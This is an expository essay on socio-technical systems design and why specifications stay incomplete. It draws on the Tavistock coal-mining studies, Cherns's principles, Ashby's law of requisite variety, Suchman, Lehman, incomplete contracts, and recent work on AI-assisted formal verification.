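# Socio-technical systems design and why technical specifications stay incomplete

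## What socio-technical design is and what it says about specifications

Socio-technical design is an approach to organising work in which designers plan the jobs, teams and machinery together. Without it, an engineer might choose the machinery first and leave managers to fit jobs around it. The approach grew out of research in British coal mines after the Second World War. By the 1970s, companies in Scandinavia, western Europe and North America were trying it in their factories, and researchers had begun to use it for office computer systems.

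Much of the approach concerns what designers should write down in advance. A specification states, before a system is used, what the system must do and how it or its users must behave. Job descriptions, operating procedures and lists of software requirements are specifications. Socio-technical writers hold that no specification covers everything the work will require, so the people who use a system must keep adjusting it. They also advise designers to specify less than they could.

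### The Tavistock Institute and the quarrel with Taylor

A group of therapists, researchers and consultants founded the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London in 1946. They had developed ways of helping war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life, and they thought some of these would be useful in industry. Enid Mumford, who brought socio-technical design to computer systems, writes in *The story of socio-technical design* (2006) that the founders saw industry as degrading many of its lower-ranking employees, who spent their days on simple, routine tasks.

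The idea of a socio-technical system came out of the Tavistock Institute's first coal-mining project, in 1949. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Eric Trist (1981) recalled that he and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, had seen groups of men there run their own work well with very little supervision. Another Tavistock project was meanwhile studying an engineering company purely as a social system. Managers there had adopted progressive personnel policies and relations with labour had changed a great deal, but nobody had changed the jobs, and the split between the shop floor and everyone above it was as wide as ever. Trist concluded that it made no sense to study the social side of a workplace apart from the technical side.

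The Tavistock researchers were arguing against scientific management, a doctrine the American engineer Frederick Taylor set out in 1911. Under it, engineers study each task and prescribe the one best way of doing it, which supervisors then enforce. Trist had seen something similar in the jute mills of Dundee in the late 1930s, when managers "rationalised" the spinning section. The change put some people out of work, took the skill out of the remaining jobs and extended managerial control. Workers told interviewers that they might as well be unemployed.

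Trist also had the practical objection that a worker with one narrow task often cannot deal with anything unexpected, even close at hand. The firm therefore adds a supervisor, and then more supervisors, specialist staff and written procedures. His colleague Fred Emery distinguished two kinds of spare capacity. A firm can have spare parts, meaning workers who are cheap to replace and quick to train, or spare functions, meaning people who each know more jobs than they need today. Emery and Trist thought that only a firm with spare functions could adapt when its surroundings changed fast.

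### The vocabulary, in one small shop

In the early 1950s the Tavistock researchers came across a national retail chain of small shops. Each shop had four to six employees with all-round skills, who shared the tasks. The "manager" was a charge-hand, a worker who leads the others while doing the same job. A present-day shop of this sort might be a grocer's with five staff, two tills, a wall of fridges and a computer that orders the stock.

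The socio-technical system is the five people, their rota and habits, and the equipment, seen as one system that sells groceries. Writers do not quite agree on where the social half ends. Trist counted people on one side and equipment on the other, while Mumford put the work structure that comes with a technology on the technical side. The difference matters because if "one person per till" counts as part of the till, nobody thinks to ask whether the staff could arrange it differently.

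Joint optimisation means designing the two sides together so that improving one does not harm the other. Suppose the chain's engineers want the ordering computer to work from sales figures alone, and lock the order so that no one can tamper with it. That may be the tidiest technical design, but an assistant who knows about Saturday's school fair cannot order extra rolls. Letting everyone keep ordering by hand would please the staff but waste the computer. A joint design might have the computer propose an order and let the staff amend it before a cut-off time. Emery argued that equipment follows the laws of nature while people have purposes of their own, and that the work needs both, so perfecting one side alone makes the whole worse.

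A variance is a departure from the expected course of the work that someone has to deal with, such as a delivery that comes two hours late or a fridge that warms up overnight. Trist called a variance "key" if it significantly affects the quantity or quality of what the workplace produces, and also its operating or social costs. His method of analysis included a table of key variances, used to find out how far the people in the system could control each one. In the five-person shop, whoever notices the warm fridge moves the milk, whereas in a shop on Taylor's lines the shelf-filler reports it to a supervisor and leaves the milk where it is in the meantime.

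Responsible autonomy is a group's authority to organise its own work, combined with responsibility for the whole result. Ravn (2019), in *Minimal critical specification and collective organisational redesign*, draws three traits of such groups from the Tavistock mining studies. Members share responsibility for a definable total task with measurable results, depend on one another, and have some freedom in dividing up the work. The shop's staff would answer jointly for the day's sales and the food thrown away, and would decide among themselves who stacks and who serves. Trist added that no group in an organisation is ever completely autonomous, and head office would still set the shop's prices and sign its lease. The supervisor would manage the conditions around the group so that the staff could run the work themselves.

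### Specify the essential, and no more

The best-known rule for how much head office should write down for such a shop is minimal critical specification, proposed in 1974 by Herbst, a Norwegian researcher who had once been on the Tavistock's staff. As Ravn quotes him, designers should identify the smallest set of conditions that will create "viable self-maintaining and self-adjusting production units". In Herbst's ideal case, the unit needs no outside supervision of its internal work and no member whose job is to supervise or coordinate. Management supports the unit and handles its dealings with the outside world.

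Albert Cherns, a British social scientist associated with the Tavistock, gave the rule its usual form in 1976. Under it, designers must identify what is essential, specify it, and specify nothing more.

People tend to remember the second half of the rule. Mumford reports that it is commonly read to mean that managers should tell workers what to do and let them decide how. That is usually a fair guide, but it is looser than what Cherns wrote. "Unplug the meat slicer before you clean it" is an instruction about how to do a job, and it is essential, so the first half of the rule can require a good deal of detail in places.

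Cherns's wording also leaves open who decides what is essential, and a nervous manager could call everything essential. Herbst's version is more helpful here because each item can be tested by whether the unit needs it to run itself. By that test, the chain must guarantee staff access to their own stock and sales figures, which a manager thinking only of safety and theft might never put on the list. The test would also exclude a prescribed order for filling the shelves.

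The rule conflicts with ordinary project planning, where, Ravn observes, planners often specify as much as possible to keep control. Ravn tried the rule at a yard that builds processing facilities for offshore oil and gas platforms. Managers, supervisors and worker representatives redesigned the flow of materials together. After a year the organisation's view of the new design was modestly favourable, and Ravn does not generalise from a single case.

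Minimal critical specification was one of nine principles that Cherns published in 1976. In Mumford's summary they come to this:

1. **Compatibility:** design by means that match the aim, so that a democratic workplace comes out of a democratic process.
2. **Minimal critical specification:** specify the essential and nothing more.
3. **The socio-technical criterion:** eliminate variances, or control them as close as possible to where they arise.
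4. **Multifunctionality:** give groups more skills than their daily work requires.
5. **Boundary location:** divide work between groups at natural breaks, and keep knowledge moving across the divide.
6. **Information:** send it first to the people who will act on it.
7. **Support congruence:** back up the behaviour the design calls for, starting with management's own.
8. **Design and human values:** offer jobs that are reasonably demanding, with room to learn and decide, social support, a link to life outside and a desirable future.
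9. **Incompletion:** expect to go on redesigning.

Cherns revised his list of principles in 1987. *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義* (森田, 2007), a Japanese study of how the principles developed, includes a table of them. The table has entries for power and authority and for organising the period of transition, neither of which was a separate principle in 1976.

Several of the other principles exist to make the second one workable. If the chain leaves the rota to the staff but only one of them can use the ordering computer, the freedom is of little use. Mumford records a distinction between semi-autonomous groups, which have the authority to decide but may lack the means, such as a decent information system, and self-managing groups, which have both. Groups also need support from above. Trist's research centre studied the work teams of a very large organisation and found that, of 90 that had existed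 at some time over ten years, two were left. Layoffs in a recession had broken up some of them, but a principal reason for the failures was that the rest of the organisation did not support the teams. They faded once the person who had started them moved on, however well they had done economically.

### Incompletion, or the Forth Bridge principle

Cherns's ninth principle is that design does not end when people start using the system. One reason, in Mumford's summary, is that new demands and conditions keep arising around a workplace and force people to rethink its structure and objectives. Cherns gave another reason, that "the closure of options opens new ones" (quoted in the trade magazine Quality Digest). As soon as a design is put into effect, people can see from its consequences where it needs redesign, so on this view a workplace would outgrow its design even if nothing around it changed.

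In the grocer's example, suppose the chain replaces one of the two tills with self-service machines. Queues shorten, as planned. But the staff used to learn at the till what customers couldn't find, and they adjusted the orders to match. Now they hear less of this, and the orders get worse. Someone also has to stand near the machines to approve alcohol sales, which leaves shelves unfilled, so the staff ask for a later delivery. None of these problems existed before the machines came, and each remedy, though sensible, changes the conditions for the next.

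The principle was later named after a railway bridge in Scotland whose repainting was said never to end, because by the time the painters reached the far end, the first end needed painting again. According to Quality Digest, the bridge had never had a complete fresh coat until 2002. The comparison illustrates the endlessness of design work better than its cause. The painters repeat the same job because rust returns whatever they do, whereas Cherns's designers return to a workplace that their own last round of work has changed.

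Herbst's rule is that designers should decide only the essentials beforehand and leave as much as possible for later, even until the plant is running. Design and operation then become one continuous process, and the people who do the work can take part in it. Trist concluded that, if the rule is right, the usual handover, when a project team declares the system finished and leaves, happens at an arbitrary moment.

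### A fact and a piece of advice

Incompletion and minimal critical specification are separate claims that need separate arguments, though they are similar and writers often merge them. STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)*, a history written for practitioners, presents both as advice to specify only what is essential so that options stay open.

The first claim is factual. Designers will always leave out something that the work turns out to require because, as Ravn says, the variety of disturbances a system can meet is in principle unlimited. The second is advice that designers should deliberately leave out some things they could have included. For example, a grocer's handbook might not say what to do when the card network fails on Christmas Eve because nobody thought of it, and a gap like that is more or less unavoidable. The handbook might also have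 no rota because head office decided that the staff should draw up their own.

A manager can accept that specifications stay incomplete and still reject the socio-technical advice. For example, an area manager who knows that her handbook will never be complete might tell staff to ring her about anything it does not cover, then add a page after each call. She agrees with Ravn about disturbances, but she responds by rewriting the handbook more quickly. This is still Taylor's method, even though she recognises its limits.

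A person can also favour leaving decisions to workers without believing that specifications are incomplete. A shop owner with thirty years' experience may believe she could write down everything that happens in her shop, yet still leave the rota and the window display to her staff because she thinks people learn more and work better when they make some of the decisions. Cherns's eighth principle supports her view. Mumford names the humanising of work and democracy at work as the movement's two most important values, and neither depends on handbooks being incomplete.

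The incompleteness of specifications is a reason to leave decisions to the people closest to the work only if they handle the unforeseen better than somebody above them would. Trist wrote that, over a large array of situations, a group can control a wider range of variances than individuals who each answer separately to an outside supervisor. That is an empirical claim, and his wording leaves room for exceptions. The retail chain that the Tavistock researchers had found responded to growth with more specification, even though bigger shops with more goods probably had more surprises to deal with. As the chain enlarged its shops and widened its range of goods, it introduced formal controls and specialised jobs with different statuses and rewards.

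## Why a specification of a work system stays incomplete

Ravn expects gaps in any specification because the variety of disturbances has no limit in principle. Writers on cybernetics, anthropology, software engineering and economics have argued for similar conclusions for other reasons. Some argue that nobody could write a complete specification, others only that nobody would find it worth the trouble. The difference matters more now that software can write much of a specification.

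### More disturbances than responses

Cybernetics is the study of how systems behave in response to feedback. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treats regulation as a game for two players with a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. Ashby assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so a regulator who always gives the same response gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

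Suppose a shop can face 64 kinds of disturbance and has a handbook with 16 responses. Each response can produce a given outcome, such as "shelves full at opening time", for at most one kind of disturbance, so the staff can bring about that outcome for at most 16 of the 64. The same limit applies to every other outcome, so the 64 disturbances must lead to at least 64 ÷ 16 = 4 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the staff need at least 64 responses.

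Ashby preferred to count in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In base 2, the disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the responses have 4, so the outcomes must have at least 2 bits, which means at least four of them. In general, V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

Ashby remarks that no invention can overturn the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. A given workplace may not resemble such a table, however. One response often deals with several disturbances, as when closing the shop door keeps out rain, wasps and a stray dog. The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for this buffering by subtracting a further term, K, from the minimum. The 16 responses could be enough if each gave the same result for four disturbances at a time. Ashby also points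 out that many systems manage with incomplete regulation. An animal can become fairly thirsty and recover, and a grocer can run out of rolls on a Saturday and stay in business.

A more serious difficulty is that the law is about the number of different responses available, and a single sentence in a handbook can produce many. "Order as many rolls as we sold last Saturday, less what is in the freezer" can produce a different order every week. A short handbook may therefore supply plenty of variety, and the law alone does not prove any handbook incomplete. That conclusion also requires Ravn's premise that nobody can draw up a final list of disturbances. The law is also no reason to prefer people to machines, since anything with enough responses and enough information would satisfy it.

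People on the spot have an advantage in information. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers send the general reports, each at 60 letters a minute for eight hours, with two bits to the letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits a day about an enemy capable of ten million, or less than 6%. The general's orders, at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, come to 360,000 bits. A head office that runs its shops by weekly report and memo is in much the same position. This limit on information is a rather stronger argument than the bare count of responses for Cherns's advice to control variances close to where they arise.

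A large system may still be controllable when its specification is incomplete. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a short guide to Ashby's book, highlights his "very large system", which is too big for anyone to specify fully and which people must regulate without fully knowing it.

### Applying a rule takes judgement

Even if a specification listed every disturbance, staff would still have to recognise which one they were facing. The rule "If a customer is abusive, ask them to leave" does not settle whether a man shouting because he has trapped his hand in the door is abusive. Head office can define abuse, but the definition will also contain vague words, and somebody must judge whether they apply. Each new rule changes what has to be judged without removing the need for judgement. Philosophers associate this regress with Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman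 applied a version of it to machine design in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987).

At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, Suchman studied a computerised help system attached to a large photocopier. The system asked users what they wanted to copy, selected a plan for the job and displayed the instructions one step at a time. Its designers assumed that users would follow the plan, so the machine treated a button press or a lifted cover as a step in it. Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs. Because they had to talk to each other, she had a record of what they thought was going on. She set out the transcripts in columns that showed what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, the few actions it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reasons for those displays.

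The machine detected very little. It registered none of the users' talk, and none of the pointing and looking around that they relied on to work out what an instruction referred to. When an instruction reappeared on the display, it could mean "do the same again for the next page" or "that went wrong, try again". Users sometimes took the wrong meaning, and the machine, unlike a human helper, could not detect which one they had taken. At other times they made a mistake that looked like a correct step, and the machine went on issuing instructions for a job they were no longer doing.

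Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine its course. A canoeist about to run rapids may study them from above and plan a route, but once in the water relies on skill. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position to use that skill.

A study of novices with one photocopier cannot establish a general truth about rules, so the general claim rests on the philosophical argument, which proves less than it may seem to. Applying a rule always takes judgement, but usually so little that nobody notices. Staff can apply "unplug the meat slicer before you clean it" in the same way for thirty years. An instruction can be incomplete in the philosopher's sense and still be good enough for every practical purpose. The argument matters mainly where cases vary widely or where readers, like Suchman's novices, lack background knowledge that the author assumed.

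### Programs that change what people need from them

In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), the computer scientist Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, classified programs by how they relate to the world. What he called an S-type program is judged only against its specification. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, is correct if it meets the mathematical definition, and it stays correct. An E-type program, such as one for air-traffic control or stock ordering, becomes part of the activity it serves, and people judge it by whether they are satisfied with the results.

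Lehman's argument resembles the one behind Cherns's principle of incompletion. An E-type program is built on a model of some activity. Installing the program changes that activity, so the model becomes partly wrong. When people correct the model, they change the activity again. Under Lehman's law of continuing change, an E-type program in use must keep changing or become steadily less satisfactory. Under a companion law, it also grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent this.

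"Law" is a strong word for generalisations from a modest number of programs, and later evidence has counted against some of Lehman's laws. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that the Linux kernel was growing at an increasing rate, when Lehman's work had led them to expect growth to slow. The law of continuing change has held up better, though partly because it is hard to refute. If people go on using a program that hasn't changed, a defender of the law can always say that they are less satisfied with it than they were.

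The reasoning also doesn't account for the size of the changes. Lehman's argument shows that a first specification will need revising, but each revision might prompt a smaller one until the shop and its software more or less settle down. For the argument to show that revision never ends, either each round must create about as much new need for change as it removes, or the outside world must keep adding more. The second condition is plausible for a business with competitors.

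### Regulations and what people make of them

Gerhard Fischer and Thomas Herrmann argued in 2011 that designers cannot determine the social side of a socio-technical system as they can conventional technology. Herrmann explains the reasoning more fully in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026). What management prescribes takes effect only as far as it becomes part of everyday practice. Practice depends more on conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that group members expect of each other because the patterns have worked. Conventions grow largely out of informal talk, which by definition has no specified time, place, purpose or participants.

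Suppose the grocery chain requires staff to log each damaged item before throwing it away. Staff do this on quiet mornings, but on Saturdays, when there is a queue, they put damaged goods in a crate and log them all at closing. New staff learn to use the crate from their colleagues. Because the log shows when items were entered, an analyst at head office wrongly concludes that most breakages happen at nine in the evening, when the store closes.

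Users similarly negotiate how to use a tool and tailor it, sometimes going beyond what its designers intended and what the organisation's rules allowed. Herrmann calls this process appropriation.

This is an argument about compliance, though, because the rule on damaged goods had no gap and the staff did something else. It becomes an argument about incompleteness only if the specification is supposed to describe the whole work system, including what people will actually do. A manager in Taylor's tradition would reply that the shop needs closer supervision. That reply has some merit, since airline crews follow written checklists very closely after extensive training and inspection. Herrmann also grants that organisational design can partly shape practices. The defensible conclusion is that a designer who has finished writing the rules does not yet know how people will do the work.

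### Too many cases to write down, and no agreement on some

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties must do in every eventuality. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and economists usually explain this by cost. The parties cannot foresee everything, and clauses for much of what they could foresee would cost more than they saved. If a clause costs £200 to draft and agree, and deals with an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £5,000 of trouble, it saves £5 a year on average and takes forty years to pay for itself, so sensible parties leave it out. There are also conditions that both sides understand but no court could verify, such as whether an employee was really trying.

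In a 1986 paper, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out that it matters a good deal who has the right to decide the cases a contract leaves open. Socio-technical writers similarly ask who decides the cases a handbook leaves open.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the theory of incomplete contracts to artificial intelligence in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a contract with a reward function, the numerical score that designers train an AI system to maximise. In one of their examples, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its way. If the reward takes no account of vases, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking it. A human worker with the same written task would walk round the vase, because law, custom and ordinary understanding supply terms that nobody wrote into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and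 Hadfield conclude that designers should expect gaps in reward functions and look for ways to let AI systems fill them from similar outside sources.

The cost argument showed that a complete specification was a poor investment, not that it was impossible. Because the argument depends on prices, its conclusion may no longer hold when they change.

A specification can also stay incomplete because people disagree about what the system should do. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish two situations that people often confuse. Under normative uncertainty, the system can still learn something about how it should behave, and better data would help. Under normative indeterminacy, the people involved have no common standard, which leaves the specification "problematic or incomplete". For example, a shop may have unsold bread at closing time that head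 office wants to throw away to protect the full price, the staff want to take home, and a local food bank has requested. More information about the bread would not settle this disagreement. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give the people affected a way to object, and to treat their objections as evidence that the specification may need to change.

Disagreement does not seem to leave a gap in a specification if someone has the authority to settle it. Once head office has written "bin the bread", the handbook is complete on that point, even if the staff think the rule is a bad one. How useful this is in practice depends on whether the people who were overruled accept the decision, so Herrmann's points about conventions apply here too.

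### What a proof of correctness leaves open

In formal verification, people prove mathematically that a program satisfies its specification on every possible input. It is fair to ask why a work system that consists partly of software should not meet the same standard.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm at the American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland. On 5 October 1960, the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States because its radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. Officials conferred informally, noted that the Soviet leader was in New York, and concluded that an attack was very unlikely. Smith argues that proving the system's program correct would not have helped, because nobody had thought to include the moon in the specification.

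A proof of correctness compares a specification, which describes what the result should be, with a program, which describes how to get it. Smith's example is a program for factoring numbers, with the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14 and gets back 1 and 14, which is valid but useless. The programmer rules out 1 as a factor, repeats the proof and may now get −1 and −14. Smith thought that computer scientists should replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He still thought that attempting a proof was useful, because it forces people to be explicit and often reveals errors.

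A specification and its program both rest on a simplified model of the world, and a proof that the program meets the specification does not show how well the model fits. Smith asks the reader to imagine ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who will deliver anything that meets the contract. The buyer specifies the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but does not specify that the refrigerator must not be a plastic bag, weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles when somebody opens the door. Contracts between people work because both sides fill in such requirements from common sense.

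Smith's essay also makes an argument from scale that is clearly weaker in 2026. In 1985 researchers could verify programs of several hundred lines at most, while the planned American missile defence system would need ten million. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. He reasoned that it does little harm if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

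On 22 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a project of this kind in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and a partner called Theorem used Anthropic's Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, and found bugs in the process that had escaped notice for years. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume that each program does one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed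 amount of memory.

These programs meet specifications that are complete for one property, the absence of crashes. A fuzz test tries some inputs, whereas the proof covers every input up to the limit. But the property is narrow, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs. For example, a library for reading photographs could turn every red patch green without crashing. The property is also unusually easy to agree on. Almost nobody wants a crash, so Anthropic did not have to find out what the users of 123 libraries wanted.

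A specification is harder to write when it has to express what a particular task is for. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined programs that a Claude model had written in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. When they reproduced another team's method, the checker accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at a set of simple coding problems. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a named part of a separate specification, and 94.7% had no formal guarantee about their results. The method did not require such guarantees, so the figures show a weakness in "percentage verified" as a measure rather than in the method. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a proof without a tie to the specification is not necessarily empty.

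The paper's own system is stronger evidence, because it releases only programs that have that tie. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed tests withheld from the system. The paper shows how this can happen with a program meant to find the largest number in a list. The specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, so a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof.

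Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step of algebra to translate into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model behind it. They work for a verification company that sells expertise in both, but Kleppmann also expected the challenge to move to defining the specification. Hillel Wayne, who teaches the design language TLA+, adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that some properties cannot be stated in a given formal language.

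People can fully specify a component's property when they can fix the range of inputs and the machine and agree on what counts as success. The chain could prove that its ordering program never orders a negative number of rolls or sends the same order twice, but not that the orders will suit the shop, because that depends on the school fair, what the assistants know about it and whether they bother to amend the order. Some cases fall in between. Smith, borrowing a term from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, says that modelling works best in "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear beforehand. Warehouse inventories are fairly systematic. A telephone company can model its connections very well but can hardly model the conversations.

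People who work with a system make it harder to specify. Smith saw that leaving them out allows stronger proofs, but also that people caught the error at Thule. Designers can try to avoid the problem by specifying how the machine will respond to each operator action. They then prove that it will raise the voltage on a certain wire, not that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real, which is what everybody cares about. Software safety specialist Nancy Leveson later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column that the blogger egdaylight discusses alongside Smith's essay.

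### What better AI could change

Better AI could weaken the argument from drafting costs more than the other arguments. If a clause costs ten pence to draft instead of £200, it is worth including one for a one-in-a-thousand event, and a language model can list hundreds of such events. Someone still has to check that the clauses are correct and consistent with one another. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing software that were nearly perfect in grammar but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. That figure will probably improve, and as it does, drafting costs will justify fewer gaps in specifications.

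AI also weakens the argument from variety, at least in its simple form, because a system that composes a response to each situation has far more than sixteen responses to choose from. It still needs information about the school fair, and Ashby's limit on information applies to it as much as to a general. Herrmann points out that self-adapting AI can also create disturbances by causing variances nobody asked for, though he adds that some of these may be improvements.

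A current AI model with a camera and a microphone could follow much of what the photocopier users in Suchman's study said to each other and ask which page they meant, which might remove most of their trouble with the machine. The regress of rules would remain, but the model would now make the judgements about how to apply them, and the organisation would have to learn from experience how it makes them.

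Better AI weakens the other arguments much less. It can calculate what each way of disposing of the bread would cost, and perhaps suggest a compromise, but it cannot give people a common standard if they lack one. Staff will also still form conventions, soon including some about which of the computer's suggestions to ignore. Herrmann expects rules from above to have even less influence where AI agents take part in the negotiations themselves. He thinks an organisation that accepts all this can either use only AI that has proved highly reliable or use less reliable AI under strict human oversight, so that people and the system make up for each other's weaknesses.

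Lehman's argument probably becomes stronger, because software that anyone can alter in an afternoon will change more often, and so will the work around it. Software that learns from its users changes without anyone altering it. In a paper summarised in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration*, Sharon Parker of Curtin University and her colleagues restate socio-technical theory to account for such changes. They describe "co-evolving" socio-technical systems, in which human and technical roles change continuously and affect each other. Their theory puts more weight on time than the earlier theory based on studies of coal mines, since people and technology keep adapting to each other after installation. It also follows the changes through several levels, from the individual worker to government regulation. The usual sequence, in which a company designs a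 technology, installs it and then helps workers adapt, does not allow for this continuing change.

Their proposal is a research agenda and does not yet include a test of whether organisations that follow it do better, but it gives a good example from predictive policing. A program used past crime data to forecast where crime would occur, police went to those places, and crime there fell. The program then rated those places as safe because of the lower figures, so the patrols left, offenders adapted and crime rose again. The developers did not understand how officers used the forecasts, and the officers did not realise that their patrols were altering the data. A rule to discount the effect of patrols might have helped for a while. But the right place to send a patrol depended partly on how offenders had responded to the last one, and nobody could have specified that beforehand.

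## Coal mines: two ways of organising the same machinery

The Tavistock researchers' best evidence for leaving decisions to a group came from the British coalfields of the 1950s, where teams of miners used the same equipment under very different rules about who did what.

### One cycle, three shifts

In longwall mining, miners take coal from a single long wall, the face, and move their equipment forward each time they clear a strip. The pits in this study had mechanised only part of the work. A typical unit, or panel, had two 80-yard faces, one on either side of a tunnel. Conveyor belts along the faces fed a main belt, which carried the coal to a hopper above the tubs.

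On the cutting shift, cuttermen ran an electrical machine along the face to cut a slot under the coal. Scufflers cleared out the slot, a driller bored holes, and explosives brought the coal down. On the filling shift, fillers shovelled the coal onto the conveyor and put up roof supports as they cleared the ground. On the third shift, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports up to the new face while stonemen extended the tunnels. The pit could raise coal to the surface only at fixed hours, so managers planned for one complete cycle a day.

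Any fault in one shift's work affected the next shift. Coal that the cuttermen failed to free had to be dug out by hand, and the pullers could not move the conveyor while coal lay in its path. Supports that the pullers left lying about got in the way of the cutting machine when the cycle started again.

Trist and Bamforth described the effects on the men in a 1951 paper, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast guide to the paper, summarises its comparison of the longwall with the older method, in which small teams dug short faces by hand and each team did every task. The longwall spread men along the face and across three shifts, so nobody saw the whole job. Morale fell, and men quarrelled and blamed each other. Managers could no longer watch the whole operation either, so they added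 layers of supervision. In Trist's later account, each man now had one task, and supervisors coordinated the tasks by coercion.

The self-managing groups that the two researchers had seen in 1949 worked in the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire. Better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible there, and the miners had proposed staffing arrangements based partly on the old hand-working teams. But the regional coal board objected to any mention of Haighmoor in the 1951 paper. Its members argued that such groups might succeed on short faces but never on a longwall, so publicity would raise hopes that nobody could meet. The paper therefore left open whether the machinery or the organisation was to blame. To find out, the researchers needed a longwall face that men had organised differently.

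### Fourteen paynotes and one

The research in County Durham began in early 1955, according to McLennan, who wrote a teaching case about it. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both panels used the same cutting technology and had the same set of jobs.

The conventional panel had 38 men in 14 groups. Each group had one main task and its own paynote, the account from which its members drew their wages. Management paid cuttermen by the yard and fillers by the ton. The other panel had 41 men who shared a single paynote equally. Each man had several skills, and the men rotated tasks and shifts under their own system. Men who finished a task early went on to the next one. Durham miners called this composite working, and it is the standard example of responsible autonomy.

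| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Absence, all causes (share of possible shifts) | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Absence after accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks without losing a cycle | 12 | 65 |
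| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

The researchers also found that men on the conventional panel spent about 32% of their time on waiting, overtime and jobs outside the normal cycle. Trist and colleagues judged that 7% was unavoidable and that the other 25% was work one group had made for another. Nobody complained much, because management paid for the extra work. A cutterman who left coal behind lost nothing, and the man who had to deal with it could claim extra pay. On the composite panel, the shifts shared one pay packet, so men who made work for a later shift were making it for their own pay group. Such activity took up no more than half a per cent of the time there.

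### What happens when a belt breaks

Suppose a conveyor belt stops for two hours during the filling shift. On the conventional face, the fillers go home leaving coal on the ground. They often did this, and on average left 11% of the coal. The pullers arrive and cannot move the conveyor until somebody shovels the coal away. Shovelling is not their task, so the deputy, the most junior supervisor, has to bargain with them over how much they will be paid for it. The pullers then fall behind with their own work. The overman, who runs the night shift, takes men off repairs elsewhere to get the face ready for the morning. The haulage gets worse as a result, which makes another stoppage more likely.

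On the composite face, the men worked faster once the belt restarted. If they still left some coal, the next shift carried on from there, with no price to negotiate because the shared pay already covered the work. Under severe pressure, they did the jobs that the next cycle depended on and left the others until later. The supervisors did not have to do anything. The conventional face, by contrast, needed extra men, averaging 6% a week.

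A conventional group that finished early also could not start the next task, which belonged to another group. Delays therefore carried over to the next shift but time gained did not, so a panel run this way tends to finish late even if each group is punctual on average. A composite team that finished early could start the next task, which gave it time to absorb later delays.

The conventional face was specified much more fully than the composite one. McLennan describes it as having "clearly specified responsibilities for each shift", and its price list had 170 items, compared with seven for the composite panel. The list covered in detail who should be paid for dealing with a disturbance, but it gave nobody at the face a reason to get the whole cycle back on time. In Ashby's terms, the composite men had more responses available, and they also had the authority and the incentive to use them.

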